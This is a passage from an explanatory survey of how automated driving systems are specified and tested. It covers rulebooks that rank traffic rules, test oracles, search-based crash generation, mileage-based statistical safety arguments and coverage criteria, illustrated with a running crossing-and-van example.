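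*TR2MTL* describes a system that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. Manas and colleagues also describe an experimental system that looks up the relevant law, for example when the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, and uses a language model to guide the planning software. Such systems could save a lot of labour, particularly where rules differ between regions. But if a rule has several defensible translations, a lawyer or regulator still has to choose one.

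### A stop that Tesla did not require

A rule can be clear and still be unlawful. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States that had its "Full Self-Driving" beta software, a driver assistance system that required human supervision. The recall, which Koopman and Widen cite, concerned rolling stops at junctions with stop signs on every approach.

According to Tesla's recall report, the car made a rolling stop only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was sufficient, and none of the roads had a speed limit above 30 mph (48 km/h). Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries due to the function, and disabled it with a software update.

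Suppose a car crept through an empty junction at 8 km/h. Its robustness is +1 against Tesla's limit of 9 km/h, but −8 against the law, which requires a speed of zero. The car had no fault, so ISO 26262 doesn't apply, and it wouldn't violate RSS either if nobody was near enough to hit. The car passes verification because it meets its specification, and only somebody who compares the specification with traffic law will find the problem.

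### Ranking the rules

A car that never breaks a traffic rule can get stuck, or hit something it could have avoided by crossing a line. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, therefore propose ranking the rules, so that a car may break a lower-ranked rule to keep a higher-ranked one. They developed this "rulebook" for the cars of nuTonomy, then owned by the supplier Aptiv.

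Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible course of events a violation score of zero or more. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds spent above the limit. They advise against recording only whether the limit was broken, because a car that had already broken it would then have no reason to slow down. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision at least brakes.

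Ranking the rules also ranks the outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If every rule has its own rank, the highest-ranked rule on which two outcomes differ determines which is better, just as the first differing letter determines alphabetical order. Developers may also leave some rules unranked. Two outcomes can then be incomparable, and the software may choose either.

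In *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks*, Collin, Bilka and colleagues (2021) connected this method to ISO 21448, which requires developers to describe the intended function but doesn't explain how. All four worked for a joint venture of Hyundai and Aptiv. They worked through an example on paper with three rules, in descending order of priority: keep clear of other objects, stay in the lane, and reach the destination in zero time. The last rule is impossible to meet, but it favors faster trips.

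Collin and colleagues applied the rules to a parked car blocking part of the lane, and compared stopping behind it, driving straight past it and moving to the left. If the lane was wide, moving left ranked best. If it was narrow, moving left meant illegally crossing a line, and stopping indefinitely ranked best. They call this a logical consequence of the rules. Developers who don't want this result have to change the order or the scores, for example by allowing a smaller clearance at low speed. The study illustrates the method but included no simulation or road test, so it can't show how well a car would drive with it.

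### The double-parked van

The same problem arises if the van at the crossing is double-parked in the car's lane, next to a solid centre line. The illustrative scores below are in seconds. "Unsafe" is the time when the car is too close to something or moving too fast to stop for a person who might step out from behind the van. "Blocked" is the time the car stands behind an obstacle that isn't part of the traffic.

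| Manoeuvre | Unsafe | Blocked | Over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 0 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cross the line at 50 km/h | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cross the line at 15 km/h when the oncoming lane is clear | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

With an order like that of Collin and colleagues (unsafe, over the line, delay), the car waits ten minutes. If delay ranked above the line rule, the car would get moving, but it would also cross a solid line to save a second behind a slow cyclist. A better solution, based on an example by Censi and colleagues, is to add a separate rule against being blocked and rank it above the line rule. With the order "unsafe, blocked, over the line, delay", the car passes the van at 15 km/h and stays behind the cyclist.

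Under this order, the car deliberately breaks a traffic rule, as Tesla's cars did with the rolling stop. But this car crosses the line because it would otherwise be stuck, whereas Tesla's cars could have stopped. Where to draw the boundary between such cases should be a public decision. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, not engineers alone, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. Collin and colleagues report that Singapore's technical reference for automated vehicles already recommends a hierarchy of rules for when they conflict.

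A car's behaviour can depend heavily on where liability ranks among its rules. Censi and colleagues made two virtual vehicles suddenly appear in the planning software of a test car, 12 metres ahead and moving towards it, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second (34 km/h) and couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake. When collisions for which it would be at fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. This matches the idea of blame in RSS, but avoiding fault makes the impact harder, which some people will think is the wrong priority.

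A strict ranking also has a technical drawback, because the smallest improvement on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. A car might wait ten minutes to avoid being a tenth of a second too close to the van. Halder and colleagues divide each score into coarse levels, so that nearly equal scores count as equal, and combine the levels into a single number that ordinary planning software can minimise. With levels from 0 to 9, each level would be one digit of a decimal number. Waiting for the van might score 0909 and passing it slowly 0021, so passing is better.

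In one example, a broken-down vehicle is in the lane. The best of five possible paths leaves the lane to pass the vehicle, avoids a collision and then returns to the lane. Another path makes slightly more progress but ranks lower because it never returns to the lane.

### Too many situations to specify

Critics of behaviour specification object that nobody can say in advance what a car should do in every situation. Collin and colleagues agree that going through all the scenarios is practically impossible, even in a small operational design domain.

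They reply that a rulebook doesn't require such a list. Its rules don't mention particular scenarios, so developers can use the same rulebook to rank the available manoeuvres in any scenario, even an unforeseen one. They don't need to write "if the lane is too narrow, stop", because the order of the rules implies it. The number of rules also stays manageable. According to Censi and colleagues, nuTonomy's cars used about 15, and they estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including a rule against scaring farm animals.

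The reply is partly convincing, but an order of rules that gives an answer in every situation may still give a bad one. The car that stops forever followed its rules exactly, and the flaw appeared only when somebody tried the rules on a narrow lane. Collin and colleagues therefore advise developers to check a rulebook against many manoeuvres in many scenarios before using it. Developers still need scenarios, but a sample may be enough to find mistakes in the rules. Collin and colleagues expect that a car with a rulebook will also do better in unknown scenarios. This is plausible, but their study didn't test it.

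A rulebook can also lack a rule, just as a list of hazards can lack an entry, and a rule about hidden pedestrians is easy to leave out. Collin and colleagues want outside observers to be able to score every rule from what happened, regardless of what the car could see. A car that passes a van at 50 km/h puts no one in danger if nobody is behind the van, so it would score perfectly under a rule that counts only near misses. It would break a rule that limits speed beside anything that hides the kerb, and an observer could still check that rule from the positions of the car and the van.

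### Recording the assumptions

Engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, together with partners in law and industry, work from scenarios instead. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) defines a behaviour specification as a consistent set of requirements for the manoeuvres a car may perform under specified conditions. The engineers accept that these conditions can never be complete. They aim to record what the developers assumed so that others can find the wrong assumptions.

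When somebody wants to cross the road a few metres from a marked crossing, developers may assume that an adult will wait for the car to pass, but a child may believe that she has the right of way there too. Passengers may want the car to stop only if a collision is imminent, while pedestrians want it to slow down early. Salem and colleagues record each decision in an ontology, a machine-readable description of concepts and how they relate. It links every permitted manoeuvre to its source, such as a paragraph of the German traffic code, and software can search it for contradictions. In their own evaluation, which covered only two scenarios, they found that making assumptions explicit made gaps easier to identify and deal with.

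Analysts use the Phenomenon-Signal Model, a related method from German research on automated driving, to identify which signals a vehicle has to receive, interpret or send to act safely and follow the rules. At the crossing, the road markings signal that pedestrians have priority, and a woman who steps up to the kerb signals that she wants to cross. If she then waves the car through, analysts who list her gesture as a signal have to decide what it means.

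*Risk Management Core*, whose rules for the crossing came up earlier, connects specified behaviour to risk. It takes 13 requirements from existing safety standards and separates how much risk a safety measure removes when it works from how reliably it works. An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) combines the two.

For example, suppose that cars passing hidden kerbs at 50 km/h would seriously injure 10 people in 100 million passes. Slowing to 30 km/h would prevent 80% of these injuries, but the software recognises the obstruction only nine times in ten. The number of injuries that remain is:

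10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.8

Better recognition could reduce this figure only to 2. To go lower, the developers would have to change the rule, for instance by requiring 20 km/h. The calculation (with invented figures) shows whether to work on the specification or the technology, which a rulebook alone can't do. However, it needs injury rates that may be hard to obtain. *Risk Management Core* also deliberately leaves open whether 2.8 injuries would be acceptable, because society has to negotiate that.

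## How each approach produces tests and decides who passes

To check that a car obeys a rule, such as slowing down beside anything that hides the kerb, testers need a situation to put it in and a way to decide whether it passed. They can get both from either a description of what the car should do or a list of what must not happen. In *The Science of Testing*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) call the first approach requirements-based testing and the second hazard-based testing. They regard requirements-based testing as the traditional method and propose using both, to test how a system works and how it may fail.

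### From a requirement or a hazard to a test

Requirements-based testing starts from specified behaviour. Take two of the illustrative conditions for yielding at the crossing: the car stops at least 1 metre before it, and brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared if the person was visible from 40 metres or more. A tester might proceed like this:

1. Choose a situation in which the conditions apply, preferably at the edge of their range. A woman is on the crossing in plain view when the car is 40 metres away at 50 km/h.
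2. Derive the expected result from the requirement. The car stops at least 1 metre short and never brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared.
3. Run the test and compare the result.

In this case, the second step reveals a mistake before anyone runs the test. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 39.1 metres to stop from 50 km/h. It would stop 0.9 metres before the crossing, so even a perfect driver with that reaction time would fail, and somebody has to change one of the numbers.

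Hazard-based testing starts from an unwanted outcome, such as "the car hits a pedestrian on the crossing":

1. Ask what could cause it. A van may hide the pedestrian, low sun may dazzle the camera, or a brake controller may fail.
2. Build a scenario that contains one of these causes, such as a child behind a parked van.
3. Vary the details to make the outcome more likely. The child steps out 15, 10 or 6 metres ahead.
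4. Run the test and check whether the outcome occurred.

Both methods would produce the simplest test, in which somebody crosses in plain view. Other tests are likely to come from only one of them:

| Only from the requirements | Only from the hazards |
|---|---|
| The crossing is empty, and the car passes without stopping. | A child runs out from behind the van, 10 metres ahead. |
| A pedestrian has crossed, and the car moves off within 3 seconds. | Low sun dazzles the camera while somebody is crossing. |
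| A pedestrian is visible from far away, and the car brakes gently. | The main brake controller fails while somebody is crossing. |
| The car reaches its destination on time. | A plastic bag blows over the empty crossing while a lorry follows close behind. |

The columns can change as the team learns. If the developers respond to the case of the child behind the van by requiring the car to drive no faster than 32 km/h beside hidden kerbs, requirements-based testing will cover that case too. It will also add a test that doesn't follow from the hazard, in which the car must slow down for the van even though nobody is behind it.

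The woman who waves the car through remains a problem for both methods. The requirements still don't specify an expected result, and a hazard-based test passes any car that doesn't hit her, whether it waits ten minutes or drives on at once.

### What practitioners report

Khastgir and colleagues interviewed 18 experts from different countries, each with more than ten years' experience in developing and testing automotive systems. The experts said the biggest challenges in test methods were defining pass/fail criteria and making sure that requirements are complete and consistent. The waving woman is an example of incomplete requirements, and the 40-metre test is an example of inconsistent ones. The experts considered a scenario good if it tests a safety goal and the ways a system may fail.

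For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023), Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 people at seven companies in Sweden. Ten of them defined a critical scenario as one that is relevant to safety and could expose harm. Others applied the term to any scenario in which a sensor function fails, to very rare scenarios, or to all relevant scenarios while the technology is immature. A claim that a car has passed every critical scenario is therefore hard to interpret unless the term is defined.

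The companies still selected most scenarios by hand. At one company, testers concentrated on ordinary scenarios early in development, because the car might fail even those, and turned to critical ones once the system was stable. Another searched recordings of hundreds of thousands of kilometres of driving for whatever had triggered the emergency brakes needlessly, and used these triggers as tests. One interviewee warned that crash records are a biased source of scenarios, because they include crashes due to drunk driving, which an ADS will not repeat, but omit crashes that human drivers avoided by anticipating the danger.

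Two newer studies suggest that the main difficulties remain. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Some compared results with requirements set before a test campaign, and some relied partly on experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. Time and money also influenced how much they tested. They reported no established method for judging whether scenarios are realistic or comprehensive enough, and no generally effective way to define when a car is "safe enough".

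*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the two questions that mattered most to practitioners at an established automotive company. They asked how the architecture of a system that learns the whole driving task affects the way it should be tested, and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. The researchers found 16 papers on the first question and only one on the second. All 16 describe ways to generate critical scenarios, so at least in this sample, research on testing methods is mostly hazard-based.

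One of the 16 looks for deadlocks, in which several automated vehicles wait for each other indefinitely. The 21 practitioners who assessed the papers considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and did not treat them as a current priority. Robotaxis blocked junctions during San Francisco's power cut, which suggests that operators of large fleets may be wrong to give deadlocks a low priority.

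These studies are small, and the same researcher led the three most recent ones and already knew some of the people he interviewed. They can't show how common a practice is. But practitioners named unclear pass/fail criteria as a major problem in both the 2018 study and one from 2026, although the number of automated cars on the road grew considerably in between.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a test passed or failed. For a calculator, one such rule is that 2 + 2 should give 4. People who test cars often don't know exactly what the car should do, which software engineers call the oracle problem.

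The simplest oracle for an ADS is "no collision", which any simulator can check. But a car that stops in a live lane for no reason still passes if the driver behind brakes in time. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) note in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that some test methods check only safety, and that a car can often pass these checks by not moving forward.

Testers can make the check stricter by measuring near misses. One common measure is time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 20 metres behind a cyclist and 10 metres per second faster, the time to collision is 2 seconds. This can identify a car that comes too close, but somebody has to choose the threshold. The stationary car still passes the check, and so does a car that drives past the van at 50 km/h when nobody is there.

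A full behavioural oracle would compare everything the car does with a specification of good driving. Formal rules can serve as that specification where they exist. But Li and colleagues found that most test methods ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones, such as stopping at red lights. Checking who has priority at a junction requires data on the map and surrounding traffic that simulators often don't provide to the test software.

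Testers can partly avoid the problem by comparing two runs that should have the same result, which is called metamorphic testing. For example, a car should make the same decision at a crossing and at its mirror image, even if testers don't know whether it should stop. In an example from Li and colleagues, LMDrive, an openly available driving system, merged in front of a car that was 35 metres from the merging point. With a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both, although the second car did not make the original manoeuvre any more dangerous. The comparison exposes an inconsistency but doesn't determine which decision was better. Metamorphic testing would miss a car that is consistently wrong, such as one that passes every parked van at 50 km/h.

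### Tolerating small breaches in an emergency

Like a rulebook, an oracle has to allow some breaches of traffic rules, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a drunk driver who has veered into the car's lane. Myers and Saigol (2020) propose a framework that does this in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. They developed it for MUSICC, a UK project that built a prototype database of scenarios for approving automated vehicles.

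Under their criteria, an ADS should never cause a collision, should allow for unreasonable behaviour by others, and should obey traffic rules. It should also leave reasonable safety margins and be considerate to other road users.

Myers and Saigol turn these criteria into two types of rule. A prescriptive rule must always hold, so a single breach in a single test fails the whole ADS. A risk-based rule instead gives each test a severity score, and the verdict depends on how often bad scores occur over many tests. Which type applies can depend on what others do:

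- If everyone else behaves reasonably, any collision is a fail, and so is any breach of a traffic rule.
- If somebody else behaves unreasonably, collisions and breaches receive a severity score.
- Small safety margins and inconsiderate driving always receive a score. For small margins, it is always lower than for a collision.

The car that crosses the line to avoid the drunk driver therefore gets a low score and can still pass. The car that stops in a live lane gets a score for being inconsiderate, which it would not get from a test that checks only for collisions.

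To combine the scores, Myers and Saigol group tests into functional scenarios, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle". Each test is a concrete scenario, with a fixed value for every speed and distance, and testers draw these values as often as they occur in real traffic. The largest acceptable share of tests that end with at least a given severity is:

a = λ/e

Here λ is the highest rate of such outcomes that the regulator tolerates for any one functional scenario, and e is how often a car encounters that scenario. Suppose the regulator tolerates one serious injury in 10 million hours of driving, and a car meets somebody stepping out from behind a parked vehicle once in 1,000 hours. Then a is 0.0001, so at most one test in 10,000 may end in a serious injury. Each limit also counts all worse outcomes, so a crash counts against the limit for safety-margin violations too.

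Whether a car passes also depends on the burden of proof. In an example by Myers and Saigol, the limit is one severe collision per 10 million tests, and a car completes 10 million simulated tests. Finishing without a severe collision wouldn't prove that the car meets the limit, because a car exactly at the limit would also have none 37% of the time. Two severe collisions wouldn't prove that it exceeds the limit either. A regulator who requires proof of safety would reject the car in both cases, while one who requires proof of danger would accept it.

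At the crossing, much depends on what counts as "reasonable". A woman who steps out from behind the van without looking may be careless, but she has priority. If her behaviour counts as reasonable, the system fails if it hits her even once; otherwise, it may hit people like her as long as it stays below the limit. Myers and Saigol leave such rules to be written for each scenario, which they consider quicker than writing a complete digital highway code. They acknowledge that they have not settled the rules, such as how much a car should slow down when the one in front drives erratically. The framework provides a good structure for a behavioural oracle, but most of the specification is still missing.

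### Searching for crashes

A tester who manually varies the van scenario may try a few dozen combinations. In search-based scenario generation, a program runs a scenario in simulation, measures how dangerous it was and uses the result to choose the next one.

In *ComOpT* (2021), for example, the program picks a point on the tested car's route and adds another vehicle that should pass through it slightly before the tested car does. If the vehicle arrives much too late, the program starts it closer to the point and tries again. The search ends when the tested car collides with another vehicle.

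Other programs use genetic algorithms, which combine the settings of two dangerous scenarios to search for a worse one. Some use reinforcement learning to train the simulated road users around the car. One of the papers that Song, Nouri and colleagues reviewed describes a simulated pedestrian that receives rewards for colliding with the car.

These methods find crashes efficiently, but many of the crashes reveal little about the car, because a simulated pedestrian made to seek a collision will often be hit however well the car drives. Li and colleagues collected figures from earlier analyses of simulated crashes. AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz are search tools, and the Carla Leaderboard is a public benchmark.

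| Source of the crashes | Crashes | Not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| Carla Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |

A search can also find the same crash repeatedly. Of 52 crashes found by another tool, DoppelTest, only four were distinct. The rest differed only in objects that should not have affected the tested car.

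Few of the people interviewed for the 2023 study in Sweden used search-based methods, though all who discussed them were interested. Their main concern was that a search can produce irrelevant scenarios that almost never occur. Two blamed this on imprecise search limits rather than on the method itself. Another pointed out that a scenario nobody has seen yet may still occur, as happened when electric scooters appeared on the roads.

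Several researchers have tried to separate crashes that are useful for testing from those that are not. Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, steer the search toward near misses and collisions that the car could almost have avoided. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes searching for collisions that the tested system has but a reference driver would avoid.

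*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a numerical rule. It samples the last two seconds before a collision, and counts the collision as avoidable if at any sampled moment the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or a clear distance ahead greater than:

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

At 50 km/h, this distance is about 16.3 metres. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, 10 metres ahead of the car, and the car hits her while there is oncoming traffic in the other lane. If an empty lane counts as clear, the collision was avoidable, because the lane was empty for more than 16.3 metres until she stepped out, but if testers measure the available distance from the moment she becomes visible, it was unavoidable, because she was then only 10 metres away.

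Under the second reading, the crash would be discarded as unfair to the car, although a careful driver would have approached at about 30 km/h and stopped. Under the first, a car that was driving slowly when somebody jumped in front of it would wrongly be held at fault. Comparing the car with a reference driver can distinguish the two cases only if the reference driver chooses its own approach speed. The car might also have been able to avoid a crash that somebody else caused, so the shares in the table don't measure how many crashes were unavoidable.

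### Tests that are too hard or too easy

Li and colleagues judge test methods by their effectiveness and validity. An effective method finds defects quickly, cheaply and comprehensively. A valid method avoids false rejection, which is failing a car for something it could not have handled, and false acceptance, which is passing a car that succeeded only by luck. They conclude that many existing methods do not meet both standards. Most search-based methods risk false rejection, while driving on public roads covers rare situations poorly and often leads to false acceptance.

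Li and colleagues give an example of how a car can pass a test by luck. Two cars approach a merging point at the same speed, and they can collide only if both are within 5 metres of that point at the same time. If their distances from it differ by more than 10 metres, the tested car passes even if it ignores the other one. Li and colleagues therefore count a test only if the car would fail by keeping its speed.

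To avoid both errors, they use short scenarios in which the other traffic has priority and obeys the rules, and calculate the hardest version that the car can handle. Suppose the tested car is 20 metres from a merging point at 36 km/h and can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Another car approaches on the main road at 50 km/h. Leaving aside reaction times and the length of the cars:

- If the other car is less than about 24 metres from the merging point, the tested car can't get there first and has to give way.
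- Between about 24 and 28 metres, it can go first if it accelerates.
- Beyond about 28 metres, it can go first without changing its speed, so the test shows nothing.

If the tested car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it also needs about 13 metres of free road after the merging point, in case a vehicle is stopped there. The hardest test that still allows the tested car to go first therefore has the other car 24 metres before the merging point and a stationary vehicle 13 metres after it.

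This method needs the car's acceleration and braking abilities as inputs, which testers may have to measure. Song, Nouri and colleagues report that practitioners found CCTest, an approach by the same group, highly valuable because differences between systems are easiest to see near the limit of what is possible.

### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

Testing the hardest case saves work only if a car that passes it also passes the easier ones. Li and colleagues call a system with this property rational. Similarly, when one interviewee in the 2023 study tested how far sensors could detect objects, his team tested the worst case and assumed that everything easier would be safe.

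Li and colleagues checked the assumption in simulation with eight openly available driving systems. Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL consist of separate modules, while InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are "end-to-end" AI systems. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with give-way signs or traffic lights:

- All eight systems sometimes went first when they couldn't do so safely. Transfuser did so in 71.5% of tests at junctions with give-way signs.
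- Five passed a hard test and then failed an easier one. They were Apollo and all four end-to-end systems, with failure rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the affected scenario types.
- Apollo waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of the merging tests.
- Autoware, MILE and Transfuser never completed a lane change. A no-collision oracle would have passed them for staying where they were.

The systems also lacked what Li and colleagues call determinacy. A car with this property brakes equally well from 27.5 metres per second whether it starts the test at that speed or slows to it from 30. Apollo needed 26 metres more to brake when it started at 27.5 metres per second, and Autoware needed 22 metres more. Only LGSVL braked consistently, and none of the eight systems accelerated consistently. A tester therefore can't treat one successful run as evidence for all the situations the car passed through during it.

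Li and colleagues conclude that no current test method can give strong enough guarantees for such systems, and that developers should design them to be rational and determinate. This conclusion may be too pessimistic about commercial robotaxis, which they did not test. Their experiments also covered only conflicts with other vehicles, from a small number of starting positions. But the results show that the assumption can fail, so developers who rely on it should test it for their own system. At the crossing, a car that stops for a child 10 metres ahead might still hit one who steps out at 15 metres, so testers should try both distances.

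## How much testing each approach demands

The amount of testing needed depends on what the developers want to claim. They must drive a car a very long way to show that it rarely kills anyone, and try a huge number of situations to show that it behaves correctly throughout its operational design domain (ODD). Tests aimed at hazards need far fewer runs, but they work only for hazards that someone has included in the model.

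### Miles without a death

Suppose deaths happen at random at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, the developers need a distance so long that a car with rate r would have only a 1 − C chance of completing it without a death. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C gives:

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the car has to drive three times the average distance between deaths at rate r.

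*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, applied nearly the same formula to American traffic. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by humans in 2013, so an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

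One death along the way raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Other claims need more driving still. Kalra and Paddock give these distances in miles, all for 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, and no event occurs in testing | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
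| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for humans, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row give the fleet an 80% chance of proving that it is safer than human drivers. They are long because it takes many events to tell two similar rates apart. If the fleet's death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, it would need to drive 215 billion miles to show the difference.

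*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism matters most for very safe fleets. If the true death rate were 80% lower than for humans, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give 177 million miles. That is too few, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than humans. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles with at most two deaths. The 11-billion-mile estimate changes little, because a fleet would have about 100 deaths over that distance.

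The same formula works for desired behaviours if developers count encounters instead of miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car yields to pedestrians at least 999 times in 1,000, they need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet of 100 robotaxis could collect these within days, although somebody has to check that the car yielded each time.

### When the software changes

The formula assumes a constant rate, but a software update can change the rate. Cruise's robotaxi hit the articulated bus because of a flaw introduced in a software release ten weeks earlier, so the miles driven before that release provided no evidence about the flaw.

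Simon Burton, a safety director at the supplier Bosch, writes in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that German cars drive an average of 3.85 million km between collisions. Demonstrating that figure with 95% confidence takes 11.6 million km without a collision. Burton adds that developers would have to start over every time they changed the function or its environment.

Resetting the mile count to zero after a software update is often too strict. If an update changes only the passenger's screen, most of the earlier miles are still evidence of how the car drives. But if it changes how the car predicts the movements of other vehicles, the developers need a reason to keep counting the old miles, such as evidence that the new software makes the same decisions in recorded situations.

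Evidence gathered before the test drive can also reduce the test distance required. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if its mileage were all that is known about it. Developers take many precautions first, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have.

For example, suppose a car's only possible death rates are 0.2 and 2 per 100 million miles. Developers who initially consider both rates equally likely need about 164 million miles without a death to become 95% sure of the lower one. If their design work and earlier tests already justify 90% confidence in the lower rate, they need about 42 million. The shorter test is justified only if the evidence supports that 90%, and a company that wants to launch soon has a motive to overstate its initial confidence.

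Burton suggests using near misses as well, because they are much more common than collisions. Statisticians can estimate the frequency of crashes from that of near misses, but only if both have the same causes. For example, a car that never detects a pedestrian behind a van may hit her without any earlier near misses.

### Counting combinations

A developer who claims that the car handles the crossing correctly has to show this for every relevant combination of circumstances. Suppose ten parameters matter, among them the car's speed, the distance at which somebody steps out, her walking speed, the height of the van, the rain and the position of the sun. If each has five possible values, there are:

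5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations

Testing every combination of ten parameters with five values each would take 113 days in a simulator that runs one test per second, and 186 years on a test track at ten minutes per test. An eleventh such parameter would multiply both figures by five. Song (2022), in *Critical Scenario Identification for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, considers it impractical, if not impossible, to identify and test every scenario in real traffic. Song cites a survey of research and industry that ranked this rapid growth in the number of scenarios as one of the two most prominent of 13 testing challenges.

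Developers therefore need a coverage criterion, which defines how thoroughly a smaller set of tests must sample the combinations. A common one, t-wise coverage, requires every combination of values for any t parameters to appear in at least one test. Under pairwise coverage (t = 2), at least one test must combine low sun with heavy rain, but no test has to combine low sun, heavy rain and a tall van. One test covers many pairs at once, so developers need far fewer tests than there are combinations. With ten parameters, they need more than 25 tests for t = 2, more than 125 for t = 3 and more than 15,625 for t = 6.

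The right value of t depends on how many conditions have to coincide before the car fails. Cruise traced the bus collision to three, so pairwise tests could have missed it. In error reports from other kinds of software, no failure needed more than six conditions, but nobody has comparable data for automated driving.

Coverage also depends on how finely the developers divide each parameter. If they test pedestrians who step out 6, 10 and 15 metres ahead of the vehicle, they can cover every value they chose and still miss a failure at 12 metres.

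### Testing the parts separately

Functional decomposition splits the driving task into steps, such as detecting an object, classifying it, predicting its movement, planning a response and carrying it out. Engineers derive a pass criterion for each step and test the steps separately. This reduces the number of tests because most parameters affect only some of the steps. Low sun, for example, can dazzle a camera but does not affect planning software that receives a list of objects.

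If six of the ten parameters at the crossing affect perception and the other four affect planning, the developers need 5⁶ + 5⁴ = 16,250 tests instead of 9.8 million.

One calculation applies this idea to nine motorway scenarios, such as a cut-in and the end of a traffic jam. The assumed parameter values allow about 10³¹ combinations. Since nobody knows how much coverage an automated driving system (ADS) requires, the calculation takes 3-wise coverage as the best case and 10-wise as the worst:

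| Coverage | Tests of the complete system | Tests of separate functions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-wise | 6.8 million | 50,000 | about 130 times |
| 10-wise | 670 trillion | 31 trillion | about 20 times |

The reduction comes partly from sharing perception tests between similar scenarios and partly from assuming that a simpler function needs less coverage than the complete system. The reduced total of 31 trillion tests is still far too high. The totals depend on assumed parameter values, so the reduction is more informative than the totals themselves.

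It also remains unproven that tests of the parts can replace tests of the whole car. Suppose the perception software is allowed up to 0.3 seconds to report a pedestrian, but the planning software is designed as if the report were immediate. Both pass their own tests, but at 50 km/h the car can travel another 4 metres before it responds. Engineers can catch this by checking that the test criteria for the parts are consistent, but only if they have thought of the delay.

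A complete set of scenario tests doesn't give a crash rate, because it counts common and rare combinations equally. If the car fails in 50 of 9.8 million combinations, it may have a collision every day or never, depending on how often those 50 occur.

### Oversampling the dangerous cases

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the basic method of importance sampling, which relates test results to real frequencies. Testers generate dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic, then weight the results to correct for this. If a case has probability p in traffic and q in the tests, each collision in it counts as p/q of a collision.

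Suppose someone steps out close ahead of the car on one in 10,000 drives past the van, and the car hits 1% of these people. The true collision rate is then one in a million passes, so a tester who simulates ordinary traffic needs about 100 million passes to observe 100 collisions.

With importance sampling, the tester can make somebody step out in half of the runs:

- In 20,000 runs, 10,000 people step out and the car hits about 100 of them.
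- Each collision has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.
- The estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million.

The tester gets the same answer with the same precision from 5,000 times fewer runs.

The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If people really step out on one in 2,000 passes, the estimate is five times too low. The tester also has to cover every kind of danger. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* describes a method that centres the tests on the most likely scenario in each group of dangerous scenarios, but this helps only if the method finds every group.

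Hazards that the model leaves out are a bigger problem. For example, the simulator might contain no lorries like the one described earlier, whose mirrored side makes the software register the kerb as clear. If such lorries lead to one more collision in a million passes, the true rate is two in a million. The estimate will stay at one in a million however many tests the developers run, and more tests will only make it look more certain.

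### Training traffic to be dangerous

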